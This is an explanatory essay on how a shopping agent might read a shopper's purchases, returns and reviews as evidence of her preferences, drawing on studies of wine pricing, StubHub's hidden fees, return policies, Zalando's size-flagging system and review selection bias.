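Given the jam study, an agent should probably treat Ruth's fluent explanation of why a product is right for her as weak evidence that she would have picked it on a page that didn't steer her. It should also remember that her silence can mean she hasn't noticed anything. But the study doesn't measure how much steering carries over into satisfaction, because nobody asked the shoppers to rate how much they liked the swapped sample. It also involved only a spoonful of jam and a few minutes, and the researchers accept that people would notice a swap in choices that matter a lot to them.

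Swapping avoids Chen and Risen's objection, since people who come to prefer the option they were given instead can't be revealing an earlier preference for it. Hall and colleagues mention their own further experiments, unpublished at the time, in which swaps substantially changed participants' preferences when they chose again. But they also quote the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson, who argues that preferences produced by the framing or context of a choice often "leave no trace" in later decisions. If Simonson is right about most steering, little of it carries over by this route, and outcomes are safer evidence than the jam experiment suggests. Hall and colleagues regard the question as open and urgent.

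### When high expectations backfire

Every effect so far has pushed the verdict in the same direction as the steering, but the verdict can also move the opposite way, as when a high price makes a bad dinner more disappointing. Gneezy, Gneezy and Lauga (2014), in *A Reference-Dependent Model of the Price–Quality Heuristic*, found both effects at one small California winery. In blind tastings of five red wines, visitors on average ranked the winery's 2004 Cabernet last and its 2005 Cabernet first.

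The owner then told visitors that the bottle cost $10, $20 or $40. One group only looked at a bottle and said how much they expected to like it. Another 166 people tasted one of the two wines and rated it. Both groups used a scale from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | $10 | $20 | $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected liking, before tasting | 3.46 | 4.53 | 5.28 |
| Liking of the weaker wine | 3.67 | 3.40 | 2.87 |
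| Liking of the better wine | 4.11 | 4.70 | 4.80 |

Raising the price from $10 to $40 increased expectations by 1.82 points. Liking of the better wine rose by 0.69 points, about 38% of the increase in expectations, while liking of the weaker wine fell by 0.80 points, or 44%. These percentages only roughly approximate carry-over, because different people gave the expectations and the ratings, and because carry-over compares a later verdict with a choice. The evidence for each change is fairly weak (p = 0.07 and 0.09), though the evidence that the two wines responded differently to price is a little stronger (p < 0.05). In a further experiment with 238 visitors, the share who said the weaker wine fell short of their expectations rose from 22.5% at $10 to 55% at $40. For the better wine, it was 7.5% at both prices.

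If carry-over can be negative, steering doesn't always make a product look better than it is. An agent that relied on the opinions of people who paid $40 for the weaker wine would underrate it. This error is less worrying for the shopper, because it works against the seller who caused it.

The paper explains the pattern with a model in which satisfaction depends on quality *q* and on a reference point *r*, the quality that the buyer expected:

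satisfaction = *q* + η(*q* − *r*) if the product meets or beats expectations

satisfaction = *q* − λη(*r* − *q*) if it falls short

Here η is the weight of the comparison, and λ is how much more a disappointment hurts than an equal pleasant surprise helps. Suppose η = 1 and λ = 2.5, the paper's illustrative values, and the weak wine has a quality of 1 and the good one a quality of 2. If a higher price raises the expected quality from 1.2 to 1.6, and drinkers can tell exactly what they are drinking, satisfaction with the weak wine drops from 0.5 to −0.5. Satisfaction with the good wine also drops, from 2.8 to 2.4, because it is less of a surprise.

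If drinkers know exactly how good a drink is, then, a higher expectation can only lower their satisfaction. It raises satisfaction when they are unsure of what they have tasted and judge partly by the price, so that they believe they are drinking something better. Gneezy and colleagues connect this to an older psychological theory, which predicts that judgements move towards an expectation when the experience is ambiguous and the gap between the two is moderate, and away from it when the gap is large.

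This suggests that, in Ruth's review of her headphones, her complaint about the battery is better evidence than her praise for the sound. If the page promised thirty hours of battery life and she gets twelve, she can measure the gap, and she will be angrier than if the page had promised nothing. She can't measure "rich, natural sound" in the same way, so if the page promised it, she may well hear it because she read it.

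Price still affected what people bought after they had tasted the wine. In the winery's last experiment, visitors who didn't know they were in a study chose six wines from a printed list with prices, tasted them and then decided what to buy. The researchers counted what 100 groups of visitors bought for each combination of wine and price. When the price of the better wine doubled to $20, sales rose from 73 bottles to 113, and the number of groups buying it rose from 20 to 38. At $40, sales fell to 28 bottles. The weaker wine sold 44 bottles at $10, 19 at $20 and 5 at $40, but a higher price would put people off even if it didn't change how the wine tasted to them. The rise in sales of the better wine at $20 is harder to explain that way, so a purchase made after trying a product isn't necessarily free of steering.

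### Hidden fees on StubHub

Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, but an agent needs to know what happens to steered purchases over months. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on StubHub, a US ticket resale site. For ten days in August 2015, the site showed half of its US users prices that included all fees. The other half saw prices without fees and learned about the fees, roughly 15% of the ticket price, only at checkout. The experiment covered several million people, who did not know they were part of it.

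| Measure | Hidden-fee group compared with upfront-fee group |
|---|---|
| Revenue per user over the ten days | 20.6% higher |
| Chance of buying at least once | 14.1% higher |
| Spending per buyer | 5.4% higher |
| Chance that a buyer then abandoned the site within 12 months | 3.3% lower |

The repeat purchases in the last row may not reflect satisfaction, so an agent that treated them as a sign of it could wrongly conclude that hidden fees did buyers no harm, and perhaps some good. The researchers could follow only people who bought during the experiment, and hiding the fees had changed who those people were. If hiding the fees put nobody off, about one in eight buyers in the hidden-fee group would not have bought with the fees in view. Buying also taught them that the site was reliable, which may have brought them back whatever they thought of the fees. Among users who had logged in before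 the experiment, whom the researchers could follow whether they bought or not, the difference shrank to 0.65% and was no longer statistically significant.

The hidden-fee group also tended to buy seats closer to the stage. They paid more than they would have with upfront pricing, but they may have had a better evening. A repeat purchase or positive review wouldn't show whether the better view was worth the extra money to them.

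The site stopped showing anyone upfront prices on 1 September. For nearly all of the following year, both groups bought with hidden fees, which steered their repeat purchases. Over the three months after the switch, the two groups spent about the same amount per purchase, which suggests that ten days of earlier experience had not taught the first group to allow for the fees. People who had visited the site at least ten times before the experiment still spent 15% more when it hid the fees, compared with about 21% for new users.

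The hidden fees had their clearest effect before purchase. Among users who reached the last step of checkout, 33.4% of those who had seen the full price from the start completed the purchase, compared with 18.5% of those who were seeing the fee for the first time. The users most annoyed by the fee presumably left at that point. The order records that agents can read don't include abandoned checkouts.

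StubHub's experiment tested one kind of steering and one kind of outcome. None of the experiments described here randomly assigned a sponsored listing, a recommendation or a livestream sales pitch and then counted how many buyers returned the item. A marketplace could do this with data it already has. Suppose that, for equal numbers of visitors, the headphones sell 100 pairs in an ordinary position and buyers return 10, while in the top slot they sell 150 and buyers return 20. The overall return rate rises only from 10% to about 13%, but the slot brought in 50 extra sales and 10 extra returns, so the return rate among the buyers it swayed is 20%. This assumes that the slot doesn't deter any buyers or change how the other 100 judge their headphones.

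### Which kinds of steering outcomes can expose

Outcomes are most useful against false claims that a buyer can check, such as that a television has 8K resolution. In the simulated shop described earlier, people who learned that the chatbot had misled them regretted their purchases far more often. Disappointment helps the agent here, because buyers are likely to judge a product more harshly the more the seller exaggerated. Rao makes a related point about placebo effects. If a lawn mower can't cut grass, no price or brand name will change that, although they might improve a buyer's opinion of a mower that is nearly as good as its rivals.

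Whether buyers complain about a hidden cost depends a great deal on when it appears. A charge that arrives after payment, such as a renewal that Ruth didn't expect, gives her a reason to complain about something she has already bought. When a fee appears at the last step of checkout, some of the surprise comes before the purchase, and those who still buy have accepted the fee, however reluctantly. StubHub's repeat purchases showed no sign of a problem. An agent that wants to correct for such fees would do better to compare full prices itself than to wait for complaints.

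Outcomes may show almost no sign of prestige pricing when quality is hard to judge. Someone who buys a decent, expensive wine may sincerely enjoy it more because of its price, tell others so and buy it again. The agent could look for blind comparisons, or check whether buyers who paid less for the same product liked it as much. The second check is imperfect, because labelling wine as cheap lowered people's enjoyment of it.

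Steering that works by forming a habit is even harder to account for. If a free trial gets Ruth used to one brand of coffee, she may reorder it out of habit, and each new order will look like a good outcome. She may also have come to like it, since tastes change with exposure, in which case the steering has altered what the agent is trying to measure. The agent can't learn from any later record of her satisfaction what she would have preferred if the trial had come from a different brand.

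## What a return says, and what keeping an item does not

A return is the closest thing in a retailer's records to a shopper taking back her choice. She has the item in hand and goes to some trouble to send it back. Most orders end without a return, but shoppers keep many things they regret buying because returning them also takes effort. An agent that counts every kept item as a success could therefore easily overestimate how often shoppers are satisfied.

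### The return threshold

Suppose Ruth buys a rucksack for $80 and can get a full refund. She would pay $15 to avoid repacking it and taking it to the post office, so returning it is worth $65 to her. She sends the rucksack back if it is worth less than $65 to her, and otherwise keeps it.

Suppose also that a paid slot steered her to this rucksack, which is worth $70 to her. She keeps it, although she lost $10 by buying it. A $60 rucksack further down the page would have been worth $85 to her, a gain of $25. The steering therefore cost her $35, but the retailer's records show a sale and no return.

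If Ruth returns the rucksack, the agent can infer that it was worth less than $65 to her, which is much less than she paid. If she keeps it, it could be worth any amount from $65 upwards to her, so she may wish she hadn't bought it or think it's the best rucksack she has ever owned.

The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability of an observation if the product suits the shopper by its probability if it doesn't. Suppose people return 3% of the products that suit them and 30% of those that don't. A return then has a likelihood ratio of 0.03 / 0.30 = 0.1, and keeping the product has a ratio of 0.97 / 0.70, or about 1.4. An agent that started with even odds that the rucksack suited Ruth would lower the probability to 9% if she returned it, but raise it to only 58% if she kept it.

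If returning things became harder, people might send back only 1% of suitable products and 10% of unsuitable ones. A return would be as informative as before, but the ratio for keeping an item would fall to 1.1, which is almost no evidence that the item is suitable.

### How the right to return affects orders

In *The Option Value of Returns*, Anderson, Hansen and Simester (2009) built a fuller model around the same threshold. A customer orders from a description and learns how well the item fits her, or goes with the rest of her wardrobe, only when it arrives. Because she knows she can send it back, the cost of a return also affects whether she orders.

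Suppose the $80 rucksack is equally likely to turn out to be worth $100 or $40 to Ruth. If she couldn't return it, she would either gain $20 or lose $40, an average loss of $10, so she wouldn't order. If a return costs her $15, she loses at most $15 and gains $2.50 on average, so she orders. If a return costs $25, she loses $2.50 on average and doesn't order.

An order from a shop with easy returns is therefore weaker evidence that the shopper expected to like the item. In the model, as the cost of a return approaches zero, customers order at every opportunity. But keeping the item becomes better evidence that the shopper values it, because the threshold for keeping it rises towards the full price.

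Anderson and colleagues applied the model to 987 customers of a mail-order clothing company over ten and a half years. Customers returned 14% of their orders for men's tops, 23% for women's tops and 29% for women's footwear. The researchers estimated that the right to return was worth more than $15 per purchase of women's footwear, about 30% of the average price, but only $3 for men's tops. But *How much do online consumers really value free product returns?*, a study of eBay, found that a full-refund policy may be worth less to buyers than one might expect, and that its value differs widely with their experience of buying online.

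The mail-order study also considers a customer who buys a lot and never returns anything, either because she loves the products or because she hates going to the post office. In the model, data from one category of goods can't show whether she finds returns burdensome or has little uncertainty about fit. The researchers therefore compared each customer's returns across all three categories and assumed that she found returns equally burdensome in each. An agent could try this with Ruth, but she shops at many places with different return rules, so the assumption would often be wrong.

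### Fees, deadlines and discounts

Return fees are now common in the United States. The National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025) reports that 72% of merchants had started charging for at least one return method in the preceding year. ConsumerAffairs' *Buy online, return in-store* lists fees for mailed returns of $11.99 at T.J.Maxx, $8 at JCPenney and $5.99 at H&M, though returning items in store is often free. So whether Ruth returns something may depend on how far she lives from a store.

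A flat return fee matters most for cheap goods. If the fee is $11.99 and returning is no other trouble, a shopper would keep a $25 shirt worth only $13.01 to her, but she would return $140 headphones unless they were worth at least $128.01 to her. Keeping the headphones is therefore much better evidence of what she likes than keeping the shirt. Among merchants that charge for returns, 53% told the National Retail Federation that their return rates had fallen.

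Some return fees are a percentage of the price. Best Buy keeps 15% of the refund on opened cameras, or $135 on a $900 model, according to Money Talks News' *Best Buy Can Keep 15% of Your Refund on Some Gifts* (2026). The fee doesn't apply to purchases made in eight states, including Ohio, so someone who bought a camera in Ohio might return it when an equally disappointed buyer in a state with the fee would keep theirs. Unopened boxes are also exempt, so a buyer who tries the camera pays more to return it than one who leaves the box sealed.

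After the return deadline, a shopper can no longer get a refund, so keeping an item is almost no evidence of how much she values it. Home Depot normally allows 90 days for returns, but this year it cut the period for Halloween and holiday decorations to 30. Someone who buys lights on 1 November and finds in December that half of them don't work as she hoped will probably be too late to return them.

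Discounts also lower the threshold. If Ruth had bought the rucksack on sale for $50, she would have kept it if it was worth more than $35 to her. Anderson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people are less likely to return an item they bought at a low price. A low return rate during a sale may therefore reflect the price rather than the product.

### Returns without dislike, and dislike without a return

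Nestler, Karessli and colleagues (2021), in *SizeFlags*, put return rates for online fashion at 25–40%, with poor size and fit as the most common cause. People often return clothes they like and order them again in another size. The agent can treat this kind of return as evidence that the shopper likes the style.

Some shoppers order several versions of a product and plan to keep one, which retailers call bracketing. In the National Retail Federation's consumer survey, 36% of people who had returned an online purchase in the past year said they had done this. If Ruth orders a coat in three sizes and keeps the one that fits, she returns two, but the purchase has succeeded. An agent that scores each item separately would record two failures and one success for a coat she likes.

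With gifts, the purchase and the return can reflect different people's tastes. If Ruth's brother returns the jumper she gave him, the return may appear on her account, but it is weak evidence of what she likes to wear. He may keep it to spare her feelings, or because he could get back less than the jumper cost. If there is no receipt or record of the purchase, Kohl's gives credit at the item's lowest sale price in the previous 13 weeks, according to Money Talks News.

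The opposite problem arises when a retailer refunds an item and tells the customer to keep it. The customer has rejected the product, but there is no return on record, which is another reason an agent needs to know more than the amount of a refund. In a survey by Blue Yonder (2026), which sells software for managing returns, 55% of Americans said a retailer had told them in the past year to keep a product they wanted to return.

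Some shoppers never get round to returning an item. The National Retail Federation asked shoppers to pick a "return personality", and the choices included a procrastinator who means to mail things back and an avoider who keeps them and complains later. Either could describe how Ruth handled the headphones.

### What the stated reason adds

The reason a shopper picks from the retailer's returns menu can show whether the item was wrong for her or arrived broken, and only the first tells us about her tastes. Market Business News' *Shoppers judge returns policies before they place an order* (2026) lists several causes that a retailer should distinguish and warns that a broad "unwanted" category can hide a problem with the product information. The table shows how an agent might use each reason.

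| Reason given | What it mostly concerns | What the agent should change |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived damaged or faulty | One item, its packaging or the model's reliability | Nothing about her tastes; check whether other buyers report the same fault |
| Wrong item sent | The warehouse | Nothing about her tastes or the product |
| Too small or too big | Her measurements and the product's sizing | The size to order, not the style |
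| Not as described | The listing, or whoever recommended the product | How far to trust that source |
| Arrived too late | Delivery | The shop or delivery method for urgent orders |
| Didn't like it | Her tastes | Its estimate of how well similar products suit her |
| No longer wanted | Possibly any of the above | Little, unless she explains further |

The menu of return reasons may not include the shopper's actual reason. If Ruth had returned the headphones because they pinched, she might have had to choose between "faulty" and "no longer wanted". An agent could not have learned from either answer that she cares about comfort.

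People also give false reasons. Loop, another company that sells returns software, commissioned a survey of 1,000 Americans who had returned an online purchase in the previous six months. ConsumerAffairs' *Return policies are increasingly deciding where Americans shop online* reports that 44% of them admitted to having at some point given a reason that wasn't completely accurate. This doesn't mean that 44% of reasons are false, because someone who gave one inaccurate reason in ten years counts the same as someone who gives one every month.

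Robertson, Hamilton and Jap (2020), in *Many (Un)happy Returns?*, asked 104 students and 30 people at a retailing conference to rate ten kinds of return from 1 (acceptable) to 6 (not acceptable). One customer couldn't work out how to use an electronic device and returned it as defective, which the students rated 3.47 on average and the conference attendees 4.27. Both groups were harsher about someone who used a coffee maker for weeks, decided she didn't like it and then claimed it was defective (4.62 and 5.03).

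In both cases the shopper blames the product for something that was a matter of taste or effort, and shops often give her a reason to. Kohl's charges a 15% restocking fee on large items delivered by freight unless they are defective. Someone who dislikes a sofa can avoid the fee by calling it defective, while someone with a broken sofa gains nothing by saying she disliked it. An agent should therefore trust "didn't like it" more than "defective". It can also look at what the shopper orders next. If she says her headphones were faulty and buys the same model again, the claim is probably true. If she switches to a softer pair, comfort may have been the problem.

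### Size recommenders and Stitch Fix

Fashion retailers have used returns for years, mostly to predict which size a customer should order. *Automated Fashion Size Normalization* (2019) describes how a group at Amazon used shoe data to estimate a hidden "true" size for each customer and each product, then compared the two to predict whether a shoe would be small, right or large for that person. If Ruth keeps a size 39 from one brand and returns a 39 from another because it is too small, the second brand probably runs small, and other customers' orders can confirm it. A later version that used Bayesian methods to handle uncertainty did better on the same data.

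*A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Size Recommendation in Fashion* (Guigourès, Sheikh and colleagues, 2019) describes a model from Zalando, a German online fashion retailer. The model learns from the size a customer buys and whether the customer keeps the item, returns it as too small or returns it as too big. The choice of size still counts as evidence, much as the purchase did in the weighted average of choices and outcomes.

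Nestler and colleagues, also at Zalando, developed SizeFlags, which uses pooled outcomes to warn all customers that a product runs small or large, rather than estimating each customer's size. For "too small", it divides the number of returns with that reason by the number of orders and compares the result with the category average. It raises a flag only if the rate is at least one standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) above the average and the number of returns would be very unlikely for an ordinary product.

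Suppose customers return 10% of jeans as too small on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If two of the first ten buyers of a new style return it as too small, the rate is 20%, which passes the first test. But a style with the average return rate would get exactly two such returns in ten orders about 19% of the time, so the system doesn't flag it yet. If the count reaches 40 in 200 orders, the rate is still 20%, but the probability of getting exactly that many at the average rate is about 1 in 100,000, so the system warns customers. For products with too few orders, the system starts from the judgement of fashion experts or from computer analysis of the product's photographs.

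Published tests suggest that a system trained on outcomes won't necessarily improve them. When Nestler and colleagues tested personal size advice based on customers' order and return histories, it raised conversion, the rate at which shoppers buy, by 2.1% but did not significantly reduce size-related returns. They report that SizeFlags did reduce such returns in large randomised tests, and Zalando has used it in 14 countries. These are Zalando's own results, but the contrast is plausible. Earlier research found that most customers who got a correct size recommendation wouldn't buy that size, because they liked their clothes looser or tighter. A SizeFlags warning that a pair of jeans runs small leaves that decision to them. It also works when a family shares one account, which would make a model of one customer's size unreliable.

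A shopping agent could also copy the way SizeFlags compares products within a category at the same retailer, where buyers face roughly the same return policy. An awkward policy lowers every product's return rate, but it distorts the comparison between products much less.

Robertson and colleagues describe how Stitch Fix sends customers more clothes than it expects them to buy and encourages them to return the rest. This changes what keeping or returning an item says about a shopper's values. If Ruth already has to send part of the box back, adding one more shirt takes almost no extra effort, so she has little reason to keep a shirt she doesn't want. But she may also return a good shirt because she needs only one.

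Suppose Ruth sends back 90% of the clothes that don't suit her and 20% of those that do. Keeping a shirt then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, compared with 1.4 in the ordinary shop, and returning one has a ratio of about 0.22, compared with 0.1. An agent would learn more about her tastes from a box like this than from a year of ordinary orders, provided she didn't mind dealing with the parcels.

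### Rejecting a product or a shop

A customer who returns a product may still be willing to buy from the shop. Montaguti, Neslin and Valentini (2025), in *Free-Riding Product Returns to Drive Profits*, followed about 1,500 customers of an online fashion retailer over five years. More returns were associated with more later purchases and more later returns. Earlier studies they review mostly found the same link with purchases, though in two the link reversed at high levels of returns.

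The two main explanations are that returning items may teach people which of the shop's products suit them, making the next order less risky, and that a fair refund may make them think better of the shop. But Montaguti and colleagues say their results are correlational, and keen shoppers would tend to buy and return more anyway. The sample also includes only customers who bought something at least once a year, so it excludes anyone who left for good after a bad return.

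How a shop handles a return seems to affect whether the customer buys there again. In one of the reviewed studies, customers spent more in the long run if return shipping was free. In the National Retail Federation's survey, 71% of shoppers said a poor returns experience made them less likely to buy from that retailer again. An agent should keep separate estimates for the product and the shop, because a smooth return may lower the estimate for the product and raise the one for the shop.

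### How common returns are

Retailers expected customers to return 15.8% of US sales in 2025, worth $849.9 billion, and 19.3% of online sales, according to the National Retail Federation. The overall rate was 8.1% in 2019, rose to 16.6% in 2021 and has changed little since. These are estimates by 358 professionals at large merchants, and they refer to the value of sales, not the number of items. Appriss Retail, which also publishes annual figures, puts the 2025 total at $706 billion.

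Return rates also differ between people. Baby boomers in the federation's consumer survey reported an average of 4.8 returns from 32.6 online purchases, or about 15%. Gen Z respondents, aged 18 to 30, reported 7.7 from 30.4, or 25%. Everyone in the survey had returned something within the year, so both figures are probably too high for the wider population. Some of the gap may come from bracketing, which 53% of Gen Z respondents reported doing. An agent that doesn't allow for such habits might conclude that older customers are easier to please.

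### Returns of products that AI recommended

A survey Blue Yonder published in October 2026 is one of the few sources on what happens after people buy on an AI system's advice. Of the 2,000 Americans surveyed, 24% had bought a product after an AI tool recommended it, and 46% of those buyers had returned at least one such product in the past year.

The 46% is the share of buyers who returned at least one recommended product, though etailment's *KI-Empfehlungen erhöhen das Retourenrisiko im Onlinehandel* describes it as a measured return rate after AI-supported purchases. Someone who bought twenty recommended products and returned one counts the same as someone who bought one and returned it. If each buyer had bought six products, and each product had an independent 10% chance of being returned, 47% of buyers would have returned at least one. The actual return rate could therefore be well below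 or well above the average for online sales.

A fairer comparison is with people who bought something recommended on social media, 41% of whom had returned such a purchase. The gap is small, and it would mean little if the AI users had each bought more items. But among those who had returned an AI-recommended product, 49% said they were more likely to return such products than ones they bought directly from a retailer, while 9% said they were less likely to. That suggests a real difference, although it relies on people's impressions of their own habits.

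The reasons are more revealing.

| Reason for return, US shoppers | AI-recommended purchases | Returns overall |
|---|---|---|
| Different than described | 36% | 20% |
| Incorrect size or fit | 23% | 42% |

Blue Yonder, which has a commercial interest in retailers worrying about returns, concludes that AI tools have less trouble with fit than with describing products accurately, and it blames product data written for search engines. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that people may ask AI systems about electronics more than about clothes, so fewer of their returns are about size and other reasons make up a larger share. Comparing returns within one category, such as headphones, would help to settle this. If the difference remained, an agent would have reason to check its own descriptions before concluding that the shopper's tastes had changed.

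### Reading a return

An agent that has access to orders and refunds could follow a few rules:

- Wait until the return window closes before treating an item as kept. Until then, the shopper may not have decided, or may not have opened the box.
- Treat products that she ordered together and that differ only in size or colour as one purchase.
- Record a kept item as "worth at least $65 to her", using the price, the fee and an estimate of her trouble, and not as "liked".
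- If a return has no stated reason, use the reasons other buyers gave. If 60% of the returns of a shoe are about size, there is a fair chance that hers was too.
- Compare a product's return rate only with those of similar products at similar prices in the same shop.

Some mistakes show up in the agent's behaviour. If it stops suggesting a brand after Ruth exchanges a medium for a large, it has probably mistaken a wrong size for a dislike of the brand. If its estimate of her satisfaction rises when a shop introduces a return fee, it is counting missing returns as approval. The same error would gradually lead it to recommend final-sale goods, which nobody can return, and to treat her cheapest purchases as her favourites because she never bothered to return them.

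## Reviews and star ratings

Reviews can be own outcomes, if Ruth writes them, or pooled outcomes, if strangers do. An agent has to read the two differently.

### Ruth's own reviews

Suppose Ruth writes in a review that her new kettle boils quickly but is too heavy to lift when full. The agent learns what she liked, what she didn't and why, which it could not have learned from an order or a return. But people write few reviews. Choi, Kim and Seo (2026), in *Do Review Solicitations Elicit Reviews Where They Matter*, studied a Korean clothing retailer. In 2019, its average customer ordered its best-selling products 2.34 times and wrote 0.21 reviews, or about one review every five years.

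Most reviews are also first impressions. Customers in the study wrote theirs about a week after ordering, which includes the delivery time. Ruth could have reported the pinching by then, but not the battery that faded after fourteen months.

A star rating depends partly on who gives it. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) had people rate quizzes that paid them for correct answers. People under 30 gave lower ratings than people over 50 who had earned the same amount. An agent should therefore compare a shopper's rating with her other ratings, not with the site's average. If Ruth has given nine products five stars, a four for the tenth is probably a complaint.

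### Who buys

Strangers' reviews come from people who chose to buy the product, mostly because they expected to like it. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, model what this does to ratings over time. A buyer's benefit from a product is

*x* + τ*q* − *p*

where *x* is how much she likes what she can see in advance, such as a book's author, *q* is how good she finds the rest once she has it, *p* is the price, and τ is the weight of *q*. People with a high *x* buy first. If they also tend to have a high *q*, as fans of an author probably do, the early ratings will be higher than most other people would give. Later buyers take the average as a forecast for themselves, and some of them are disappointed.

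Li and Hitt tested this on 2,203 hardback books sold on Amazon. The average rating fell over time for about 71% of the books and rose for 18%. The best-fitting curve for the whole sample starts at about 4.3 stars and falls towards 3.9, with half of the drop in the first four and a half weeks. Leaving out the first five reviews of each book, which friends of the author could have written, made almost no difference. Ratings were also more likely to fall if the author had already published many books and so probably had more fans.

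For 427 books, the average rating fell below its long-run level before recovering. It was lowest roughly between the sixth and nineteenth weeks, when it was about 0.16 stars too low. The model predicts no such dip if readers fully allow for the first reviewers' enthusiasm. An agent that takes early ratings at face value would make the same mistake for Ruth, and more often, because it can buy faster than she can.

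This selection isn't always a problem. If Ruth also loves the author, the fans' ratings are better evidence for her than the average reader's opinion.

### Who writes

Most buyers never write a review, and those who do tend to feel strongly. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) collected over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms for *The polarity of online reviews*. On most platforms, ratings clustered at the ends of the scale, usually the top, and more so where customers were more selective about what they reviewed. On Yelp, people who seldom wrote reviews gave one or five stars 57% of the time, compared with 36% for frequent reviewers of the same restaurants. In an experiment, people who had to review the last product they had used gave less extreme ratings than people who could choose which product to review.

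Both selection effects disappear if everyone has to rate the same product. When researchers had a group of people rate one music CD, only 3% gave it five stars and 7% gave it one. The CD's ratings on Amazon were higher on average and much more extreme.

Reviews can underrepresent unhappy customers more than lukewarm ones. *De-Biasing the Reporting Bias in Social Media Analytics* estimates that customers of Blockbuster.com, a film rental site, posted a review 32% of the time when they were satisfied, 23% when they were indifferent and only 6% when they were unsatisfied.

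The difference affects the average a lot. Suppose 1,000 people buy the same model of headphones. If asked to rate it, 600 would give it five stars, 200 three and 200 one. The table shows the average under three patterns of reviewing, the last of which is invented.

| Chance of writing a review | Five-star reviews | Three-star reviews | One-star reviews | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% for everyone | 150 | 50 | 50 | 3.8 |
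| As at Blockbuster.com (32%, 23%, 6%) | 192 | 46 | 12 | 4.4 |
| Strong feelings only (20%, 5%, 20%) | 120 | 10 | 40 | 3.9 |

In the first two rows, the headphones have the same buyers, the same experiences and the same number of reviews (250), but their average ratings differ by 0.6 stars. A shop could move its average from one row's figure to another's just by changing when it emails customers.

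Steering affects the other selection, which is who buys. Suppose the maker now pays for the top slot, which brings in 500 more buyers whom the headphones suit less well. If asked, 200 would give five stars, 100 would give three and 200 would give one. The average over all buyers would then fall from 3.8 to 3.5. But if the new buyers review at Blockbuster's rates, few of those the slot misled would post a rating, and the posted average would fall only from 4.4 to 4.3.

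A biased rating can still be useful to someone who knows about the bias. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, built a model in which buyers are more willing to report good experiences than bad ones, and fitted it to data from eBay. In simulations, a reader who allowed for this bias could tell a good seller from a bad one more than 95% of the time after 25 sales. But the model has only two types of seller, and every buyer would prefer the good one. Judging from ratings whether headphones will fit is harder, because fit differs from buyer to buyer.

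### What one more review does

The retailer gave Choi and colleagues its records of purchases that nobody reviewed, which was an unusual advantage. Their main sample covers 142,079 orders of 152 products, with 13,031 reviews and 6,856 returns. Customers reviewed about 9% of their purchases, and 90% of the reviews gave five stars.

The products' average rating was 4.86 and hardly varied. Half of the time it was between 4.81 and 4.90, which shoppers would have seen as 4.8 or 4.9 because the site rounded to one decimal place. An agent that ranked these clothes by star rating would be ordering them mostly by chance.

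Even so, the reviews helped. To measure how much, the researchers needed some products to get extra reviews for reasons unrelated to their quality or popularity. The retailer had a monthly quota of free text messages asking customers for a review. It sent one after every delivery from the start of the month until the quota ran out, usually in about ten days. For a given number of orders, each 100 extra messages produced about 1.6 extra reviews of a product, and the researchers used these extra reviews to estimate how a review affects the following week's orders and returns.

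One more review lowered the return rate by 8.1% on average, from about 55 returns per 1,000 orders to about 50. It had no clear effect on orders overall, but raised them by about 4.5% for products that had no reviews yet. The reduction in returns was also largest for those products, at 11.9%. It was 15.6% among customers new to the shop, while the researchers found no clear effect among existing customers buying unreviewed products. This fits their explanation that reviews help people judge what will suit them, since someone who already owns the brand's clothes has less to learn from a review.

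The estimates hold only if people who order early in the month don't differ in some other way that affects returns. The researchers found no sign of such a difference in customers' earlier purchases or in the products they bought. When they compared each product only with itself over time, the pattern was similar but the effects were smaller and less certain. The shop charged for delivery and return shipping, together about 23% of the average price, so the figures may not apply to shops with free returns.

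If reviews prevent returns, a new jacket will have a higher return rate than an equally good one with 300 reviews, because buyers of the new jacket knew less when they ordered. An agent comparing the two by return rate should take the number of reviews into account, or it will consistently favour established products.

### Asking for reviews

A shop can get more reviews by asking for them, but not necessarily for the products where they would help most. The table gives Choi and colleagues' estimates by the number of reviews a product already has.

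| Existing reviews | Effect of one more review on the return rate | Effect of a request on the chance of a review |
|---|---|---|
| None | −11.9% | +0.4 percentage points (not clearly above zero) |
| 1–21 | −10.7% | +0.8 |
| 22–58 | −8.5% | +1.5 |
| 59–136 | −6.3% | +1.7 |
| 137–329 | −8.6% | +1.2 |
| 330 or more | −6.4% | +0.8 |

The researchers suggest that people are reluctant to write a product's first review because they have no example to follow and their review will stand out. Sending more requests to review products without reviews would therefore do little. The researchers estimate that the shop would earn another $0.72 per message if it could raise the effect of a request for these products from 0.4 to 1.7 points, perhaps by rewarding first reviews.

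Requests also bring in different reviewers. Across all products, a request raised the chance of a review by 1.14 percentage points, from a base of about 9%, and lowered the share of five-star reviews by 1.56 points. If the people who would have written anyway gave the same ratings, roughly three-quarters of the extra reviews had five stars, against about 90% of the other reviews. Customers who normally stay silent therefore seem less delighted than those who write, though most are still happy. This evidence is rough and limited, since the vast majority of them ignored the request.

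Fradkin and Holtz (2021), in *More Reviews May Not Help*, found a similar shift in a large randomised experiment at Airbnb, which offered guests a coupon for reviewing places that had no reviews. The offer produced more reviews, which tended to be more negative. Bookings rose for a while, but the average booking was for fewer nights. Choi and colleagues report that the extra reviews didn't increase revenue, which Fradkin and Holtz attribute partly to limited supply. A flat can take only one booking a night, whereas a clothing shop can usually sell another shirt.

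An agent could ask Ruth how each purchase turned out. In Bohren and colleagues' experiment, 97% of people left a rating when the question appeared immediately and took almost no effort, and asking privately might also avoid the embarrassment of going first. But asking can change what people do next. Karaman (2025), cited by Choi and colleagues, found that customers spent less on a brand after receiving a request to review it. If an agent asks Ruth about her coffee and she then buys less of it, the agent can't assume that she dislikes the coffee. It could ask about a random selection of her purchases and compare what she does after those with what she does after the rest.

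### Whose ratings apply to Ruth

Suppose people with narrow heads give one pair of headphones five stars and everyone else gives it three. If the two groups are the same size, the average is 4.0. Another pair averages 4.2 in both groups. An agent that goes by the overall average will buy Ruth the second pair, although her head is narrow and the first would suit her better. More reviews won't help, because even an accurate average includes ratings from people whose heads aren't narrow.

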